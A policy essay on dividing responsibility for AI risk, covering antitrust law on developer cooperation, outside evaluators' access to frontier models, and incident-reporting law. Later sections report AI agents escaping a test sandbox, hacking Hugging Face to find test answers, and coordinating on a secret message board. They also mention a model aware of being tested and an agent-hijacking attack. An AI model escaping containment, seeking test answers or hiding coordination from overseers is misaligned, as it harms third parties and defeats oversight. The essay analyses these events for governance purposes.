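If we know how contributions combine, we can tell whose effort would make a difference, but not who should bear the burden. The political philosopher David Miller discussed that problem in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), using the example of Iraqi children who lacked food and medicine while their country was under UN sanctions. People disagreed about whether the UN, Saddam Hussein's government or somebody else had to put this right. Miller considers several connections that can make someone responsible for remedying a harm. In his later work these include having caused the harm, having benefited from it and being able to help. He doesn't think any of them always takes priority, so we have to weigh them in each case.

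The table applies three of these connections to risks from AI, which Miller wasn't discussing.

| Possible duty-bearer | Causing the risk | Benefiting | Capacity to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Heavy duty, because its models can do the most | Heavy | Heavy, because it has money, experts and records |
| Small open-model developer | Depends on what its model can do once others modify it | Light | Light, except before release |
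| State that hosts developers | Some duty, if it tolerates careless work | Heavy, through taxes, jobs and security | Heavy, because it can inspect and legislate |
| State that hosts none | Light, apart from careless use within its borders | Varies with how much it uses the systems | Light, though it can report local failures |

The three rules give the same result for the leading developer. They mostly do for the host state too, although people may dispute how far it causes a risk by failing to regulate. A state that hosts no developer has little to disclose and can't order a foreign company to improve its containment. But it can collect reports of failures from its own hospitals and banks, and set conditions for the systems they buy.

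The capacity and causal rules conflict when a small developer releases an open model, because anyone can download and modify it and the developer can't recall the copies. If an office for testing models and reporting incidents costs $2 million a year, a leading developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.01% of its revenue on one, while a small developer with revenue of $4 million would spend half. The small developer therefore owes little under the capacity rule, but it may owe a great deal under the causal rule, because criminals could remove a dangerous model's safeguards on their own computers.

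The party with a duty to act need not be the one that pays. Only the small developer can hold back its model before release, so it has the duty to have dangerous capabilities tested first. A host state or a richer developer could still pay for the tests. If nobody pays, the small developer can refrain from releasing the model, which requires very little capacity. The worry that paying for the tests rewards a company for doing something risky is weaker if the company gets the money only when it submits to testing and accepts the results.

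Miller also notes that capacity combines how effectively someone can help with how great a burden helping would be. The strongest swimmer may be the most likely to save a drowning person but also the most frightened of the water. Similarly, a developer may be the best judge of a flaw in its own model, while the state can more easily afford the investigation. A rule that gives the most work to whoever prepared best is also somewhat unfair. A developer that has spent years building a good safety team could end up doing the work of rivals that spent their money on sales.

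Miller offers no formula for weighing these considerations, and reasonable people could apply them differently. Somebody therefore still has to turn them into definite duties, which is part of O'Neill's point. Some statutes already do so for incident reports. Companies have also begun to divide up the work themselves. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 agreed to meet regularly, establish safety standards, and adopt internal controls and outside audits. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding".

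### How far competition law lets developers cooperate

If developers have a duty to organise, the law must allow them to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever their justification. These usually include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output.

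Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to cooperation on AI safety. The main results are roughly these:

| What developers do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Share reports of incidents and near misses | Probably low |
| Test one another's models | Probably low |
| Pause separately, without any agreement | Low |
| Share future prices or release dates | Significant, because it can help them collude |
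| Contract with the same auditor, whose findings make all of them pause | Considerable, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| Agree with one another to pause | High, because a court may see it as restricting output |
| Pause because a law requires it | None under antitrust law |

Antitrust law is a poor excuse for keeping near misses secret, because a technical account of how a model attempted a break-in needn't mention prices or launch plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly treats incident reports and defensive techniques as safer to share than release timing and the pace of innovation. The American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Congress created an exemption for such sharing in 2015.

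Pausing is harder because the features that would make an agreement credible also make it look like a cartel. Developers would need to commit to the pause, check one another's compliance and penalize anyone who broke the agreement, and a plaintiff could use all of this as evidence of a conspiracy. Pleading safety might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A company's lawyers can't count on a court being more lenient about frontier AI, though Felstead points out that it might be, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who aren't customers.

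The issue reached a court in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and the heads of rival companies publicly agreed. Within a week, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. They will find it hard to prove an agreement, because executives can praise the same essay without promising one another anything.

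Even lawful cooperation becomes less attractive if companies fear being sued. In the example of the five developers, suppose that legal advice and the risk of a lawsuit raise the cost of each disclosure from 3 to 4. Each developer's gain from universal disclosure then falls from 2 to 1, and it disappears if the cost reaches 5. Successful plaintiffs can normally recover three times their losses, so an agreement that cost customers 100 million dollars could cost the companies 300 million. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits recovery to actual losses, here 100 million, for joint research ventures that notify the authorities. It also guarantees that courts will judge these ventures under the rule of reason, but Felstead thinks the Act probably doesn't cover agreements to pause.

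Officials have been reluctant to go further. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and compared them to digging a moat, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. His concern is reasonable, because if the largest developers jointly set a safety standard that costs 2 million dollars a year to meet, they will hardly notice the expense, but it could put a small developer out of business. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said on 17 September that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

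The companies haven't all asked for the same thing. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company didn't need one to work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a much narrower measure that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their technology.

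Official guidance may be a better solution than an exemption. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and were working on new ones by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines presumed many collaborations lawful if the participants had no more than 20% of the market, so they would be of little use to the leading AI developers. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts the business lobby consulted opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned that if regulators started to weigh safety against competition, companies would ask them to weigh every other social goal too. Guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, but it would probably be enough for sharing incident records, where the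 legal risk is already low. A binding agreement to pause would be much safer with a statute behind it.

### The 2025 joint evaluation

In 2025, without any new law, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety evaluations on the other's public models and published findings. According to Felstead, one aim was to show how frontier developers could work together on safety. The exercise is good evidence that competitors can examine each other's work and publish what they find.

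The exercise was easier to arrange than general disclosure, though. A developer can read a published incident record without publishing anything itself, but it can refuse to test a rival's model unless the rival tests its model in return. Suppose that for each evaluation, the tester gives up 1 unit of value and the company whose model is tested gains 2. Each company then gains 1 unit from the exchange, and either can decline to repeat the exchange if the other does careless work. Five developers could arrange all ten pairwise exchanges and still have no common record of their near misses.

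Evidence of wider cooperation is mixed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, has a voluntary arrangement for sharing information, but Felstead found very few public details of how it works. Developers have a strong commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying their models, but accounts differ on whether they work together to do so. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites an April report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says that American companies are not collaborating to stop it.

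OpenAI and Anthropic also tested only models that were already public. This made the exercise cheaper and less sensitive, but it came too late to prevent the release of a dangerous model and couldn't reveal problems in systems a company was still using only internally. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but a competitor might learn what a new product can do and when it will appear, and antitrust authorities worry about rivals sharing that kind of information. An independent evaluator could run the same tests without passing those details to a rival.

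## What access do outside evaluators get, and can anyone demand it?

An independent evaluator can run such tests only if the developer grants it access, and for years developers decided this case by case. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explained that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, had received some non-public access and free computing power from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, but no formal commitment to provide either. In September 2026, both companies promised outsiders access close to what an employee has. Some evaluators now see far more than before, but companies that grant access voluntarily may also be free to withdraw it.

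### What evaluators need

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each word. White-box access gives evaluators all the internals and lets them train the model a little further (fine-tuning), for instance to see whether it can easily pick up an ability it seemed to lack.

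The paper combines these with how much information evaluators receive about the model to define three access levels:

| Level | Model | Information | Where it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

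The main danger of limited access is a false negative, in which evaluators miss a model's dangerous ability. Suppose a model can plan a certain cyberattack in 40% of attempts, but the public version has a filter that blocks 99% of such requests. Someone testing the public version would succeed in 0.4% of attempts. If usage limits allow only 200 attempts, the chance of seeing no successes is 0.996^200, or about 45%. With the filter off, the same 200 attempts would produce about 80 successes. A criminal who stole the model or found a way around the filter would get the 40% success rate.

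Lack of time has a similar effect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received one early version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Apollo cited the model's awareness of being tested as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment. More prompts of the same kind would probably not have solved that problem. Records of the model's ordinary work might have helped, because that work wasn't a test, but evaluators can't see such records through a public interface.

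Investigators also need enough time to work out how serious a flaw is, because their first assessment can be wrong. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another government body, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team later combined the flaws with a method for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

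The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had too much material to review themselves in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

### What an audit can establish

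Even complete access to a model doesn't show how the company uses it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should examine the whole developer, including its information security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. A model used only inside a company can still do harm. They find that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. When developers offer more access, they usually write a separate contract for each assessment. The public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

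Brundage and his co-authors grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. At the first of four AI Assurance Levels, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper says neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet. A high level of access doesn't guarantee a high level of assurance, because an evaluator might examine every internal detail of one model and still be badly wrong about a company that was hiding another.

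How much a favourable report should reassure the public depends on how likely the evaluators were to miss a serious flaw. Suppose that one model in ten has such a flaw and that evaluators never report a flaw that isn't there. If limited access lets them catch 30% of flaws, a model they have cleared still has a 7.2% chance of being flawed (0.07/0.97). If more extensive access lets them catch 80%, the chance is 2.2% (0.02/0.92). In either case, the developer could truthfully advertise that its model had passed an independent evaluation, so people need to know what access the evaluators had as well as what they concluded.

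Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and would gain influence if it became standard. But the paper's proposals would also put more constraints on auditors, who would have to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and industry. A government-backed body could also withdraw their accreditation.

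### Anthropic's terms with METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But the Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the companies' negotiations, who said that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

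On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

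Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. They receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
3. They have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it must approve what new evaluators publish because they are still learning how its models work and the two sides have yet to build a working relationship. That may justify a check for factual errors, but the power to refuse publication also lets Anthropic block findings that are correct but embarrassing.

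Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the evidence on the public's behalf and share reasoned conclusions. A public right to evaluation access would need almost the same division of labour, but here Anthropic chooses the evaluators.

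Anthropic also pays some of its outside evaluators, though it wants evaluators who own no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models. Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will also evaluate Anthropic, is a paid contractor. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, and acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. A team within Accenture that mostly evaluated Anthropic might not survive losing it as a client, even though Accenture would.

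METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey it cited had problems with its size and framing. In November, after about 11 weeks with internal data and staff interviews, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also said that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

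METR could make that comparison only because it had also read a private version of the report. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could help others go faster. The review is good evidence that METR will publish unwelcome conclusions. McCandlish also said it was separate from the new embedded evaluations, so it is weaker evidence about how the October terms will work.

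### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced pilots with four organisations. OpenAI said the organisations would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). Each organisation's access depends on what OpenAI thinks its assessment needs.

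| Assessor | What it will study | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with agreed models, periods and questions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", without further detail |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well the company's monitors catch it | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records for that run; terms of the monitoring study still open |
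| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that is only used internally |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and learns from the scores. METR can set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selected. Goodfire's assessment is the least like an audit because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the assessment looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

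Apollo has given a fairly full account of its terms. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. Apollo says the same rule applies to redactions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its two reports, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

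The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved, but it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the logs Apollo can see don't cover that week, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not that the system was switched off. Employees who haven't been approved can't raise the matter with Apollo in confidence either, because Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

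Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a different compromise, in which OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part, covers computing costs and pays no fee. Transluce controls its report, subject to redactions, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, including those about internal models.

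Transluce can ask for more access as it goes along, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Without this disclosure, a reader couldn't tell whether the evaluators had found nothing wrong or had never seen the relevant records.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators with employee-like access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but he concludes that the pilots don't meet Altman's commitment. Because OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge, he suspects the company is backing away from it.

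Other critics focus on what the assessors can't see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She thinks only two of the four assessors can talk to staff. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

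OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

These replies support the pilots as a first step, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept the promise. An employee studying a problem can usually follow it to another team without first negotiating which questions to ask. The difference is especially clear for METR, which is working at both companies. Anthropic announced that METR would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own internal risk teams, whereas METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run. OpenAI says in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed.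 But Anthropic's arrangement also came with exclusions, and its other evaluators have nothing close to employee-like access.

On 14 October, METR published proposed terms asking developers to allow private staff interviews, let evaluators publish in good time, and be open about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it said evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions. Against these terms, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI does well on openness about limits and badly on private interviews. In its own principles, released in September, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but without a deadline it could block publication indefinitely.

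### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest towards letting a public authority demand access. Article 92 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents a company has supplied aren't enough to judge whether the company complies with the Act, or when the office wants to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

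In Hohfeld's terms, the Commission has a power to carry out evaluations, which it can choose not to use. A panel of scientific experts can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, but neither the panel nor a citizen can make the Office carry out an evaluation.

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but not to use outside evaluators. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, so ignoring the Code may have legal consequences.

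The Code calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues think these standards correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but the Code doesn't specify this. A developer could offer prompts and answers while an evaluator expected access to the model's internals, and each could argue that its reading of "appropriate" was correct.

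Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, and until then these developers can decline to be audited. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own rules, so a developer with weak rules could pass and still have a dangerous model. The audit requirement also doesn't cover developers with lower revenue, however capable their models are.

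Two California bills from 2025 focus more on auditors than on access. Early versions of SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, as it stood in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency. These measures could make auditors more trustworthy, but neither text would give an evaluator the right to examine a model if its developer refused.

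Anthropic says it promised, under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". Neither description specifies how much an assessor must see, so OpenAI's pilots could satisfy the Accord while falling short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks it's plausible that they do both.

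Even government testers may depend on a company's consent. In 2025, OpenAI described its agreements with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute as voluntary. Under those agreements, OpenAI had no more of a legal duty to admit these government bodies than to admit METR, a nonprofit.

### Who could complain if access ended?

The table shows who would have grounds to complain to the developer if each of these arrangements stopped, and whether the developer would have broken a duty to the public.

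| Arrangement | What kind of thing it is | Who could complain | Is the public owed anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model that is on sale | Permission | Nobody, if the terms of use let the developer close the account | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement | METR, as far as the agreement promises continued access | Not under the agreement |
| The four assessors at OpenAI | Contracts | Each assessor, under its own terms | Not unless a contract says so |
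| CAISI and the UK institute | Voluntary agreements | The agency, probably without a legal remedy | No |
| Amodei's and Altman's promises | Public pledges | Anyone, as a moral matter | Perhaps, morally |
| White House Accord | Pledge | The government and the public, without formal enforcement | Perhaps, morally |
| EU Code of Practice | Pledge with legal consequences | The AI Office | Not directly |
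| Article 92 | Legal power | The Commission, once it has asked for access | Not directly |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Legal duty | The state | A published summary, though perhaps not as a claim of its own |

Transluce has an unusually clear route for complaints. It can take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and can also go directly to the committee. The public has no role in that procedure. In American contract law, outsiders can generally enforce a contract only if the parties meant it to benefit those outsiders, and being safer because of the contract isn't enough. The parties can also usually end an agreement whenever they both want to. If METR and Anthropic agreed next year that METR would leave, neither would break its contract with the other, however much the public had come to rely on METR's reports.

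A public pledge is harder to classify, because nobody can release Altman from it on behalf of everyone who heard him. If people acted on what he said, it seems too lenient to treat the pledge as a statement of intention that left him owing nothing to anybody. If legislators put off a law on outside audits because they believed the companies' pledges, they would have a reasonable complaint when a company did less than it had pledged, and so would the people the law would have protected. The complaint would rest on that reliance, whether or not they had a right to evaluation access before the pledge.

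Evaluators' insecure access is also a problem for the public. Suppose METR expects its access to uncover four serious flaws over the next year, and publishing a harsh finding now carries a 25% chance of losing that access. By publishing, METR would miss one flaw on average, so it would have a reason to soften the finding even if it cared only about safety. Donations don't remove this pressure, because METR would lose information rather than money. A fixed term of access that the developer couldn't cut short without good cause would reduce it. The evaluator would hold this right for the public's benefit, as a journalist does the right to protect her sources.

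No arrangement in the table gives the public a claim to have a competent, independent evaluator see a developer's most capable models and report on them. The public could still have a moral claim to this, and the events of 2026 weaken one objection to it, that the corresponding duty fails O'Neill's feasibility test. Anthropic has now given six people from an outside organisation the same access as an employee, even though that organisation also works with its main competitor. Developers can therefore no longer say, as they could before October, that no frontier company has found a safe way to do this. A much smaller company might still find it too expensive, but OpenAI would have to explain why it can't do the same.

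## Who must report AI incidents, and who may read the reports?

An embedded evaluator can read a developer's internal records, but everyone else depends on somebody reporting what went wrong. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim made the first public report without knowing who had attacked it, and OpenAI apparently didn't know either.

### Who knew what in July 2026

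OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, with its usual safety filters turned off. The agents got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. On 9 July they began attacking Hugging Face, where they hoped to find answers to the test. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), OpenAI seems to have learned that its agents had hacked another company only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the dates that followed:

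- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was among those affected.
- **19 July:** OpenAI discovered an attack on its own software repository, linked it to the cyber tests and began cancelling the affected credentials.
- **20 July:** OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face had already done so, and OpenAI realised that its agents were the attackers.

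OpenAI told the public about the intrusion on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had also promised in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) to contact any partners or customers whose data the attack affected.

On Willison's dates, OpenAI told Hugging Face about a day after it understood what had happened. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, counts from the intrusion itself, which makes it sound as if OpenAI kept quiet for ten days. The distinction matters for reporting laws because their deadlines usually run from discovery. A 72-hour limit starting on 20 July would have expired on 23 July, and a 15-day limit on 4 August. OpenAI met both limits although it was not required to, and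 only better monitoring could have warned Hugging Face sooner.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an analysis. OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore did not cover the later week in which OpenAI worked out what its agents had done, so the public relies heavily on OpenAI's own account of that week.

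### Below California's threshold

California already had a law, SB 53, requiring developers to report "critical safety incidents". Its officials said the attack fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, first published by the legal website Lawfare, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why the attack probably wasn't a critical safety incident under the law.

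Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, from a bodily injury up to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Nobody reported an injury at Hugging Face. The fourth category requires no harm, but an incident must meet all of these conditions:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
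2. It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.
3. The incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably met the second condition, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. They were less sure about the first, because it wasn't publicly known in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood later described a secret message board on which the agents coordinated, which strengthens the case that they were being deceptive. The third condition is the hardest to meet. If an incident showed that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 0.2% rather than 0.1%, the risk would be twice as high as people had thought, but a developer could still argue that a tenth of a percentage point wasn't material.

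The two authors object mainly that a developer has to know how dangerous an incident was before it must report it, when a major reason for reporting is to find that out. The report also needs little more than the date and a brief summary, so it might not reveal how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the developer took to notice, or whether anything similar had happened before.

They would require developers to report more kinds of events, but keep the first report simple. A developer would report events that were unexpected, showed advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or exposed a failure of its safeguards. Only the most serious cases would need a rapid and detailed report. GovAI similarly wants the rules to cover training, testing and internal use. It also recommends specifying which data developers must keep and independently investigating sufficiently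 serious cases. Both proposals seem right about internal use in particular, since a developer's most capable model is often unreleased.

### Reported in Brussels

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents". DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to any of four results:

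- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Any one of these is enough, as *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out, but commentators still disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think the definition arguably doesn't cover it, although non-binding European Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

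In The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a European Commission official says that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before these became public. For OpenAI, this presumably means before the company said it was involved, since Hugging Face had disclosed the attack days earlier.

A company has some reason to report an incident that the law may not cover. The Commission says that reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI later filed a separate report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki, an event even further from the Act's definition. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), written for a firm that sells AI training, suggests that a narrow reading of the law would have looked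 bad just after OpenAI had said it needed to disclose more. That is plausible, but a company that wasn't under public scrutiny wouldn't have the same reason to report.

EU politicians and officials also disagree about whether the Act covers testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes the Commission's spokesman replying that it can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, another official says more narrowly that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but will once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that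 view, a developer might not have to report a model's failed attempt to escape.

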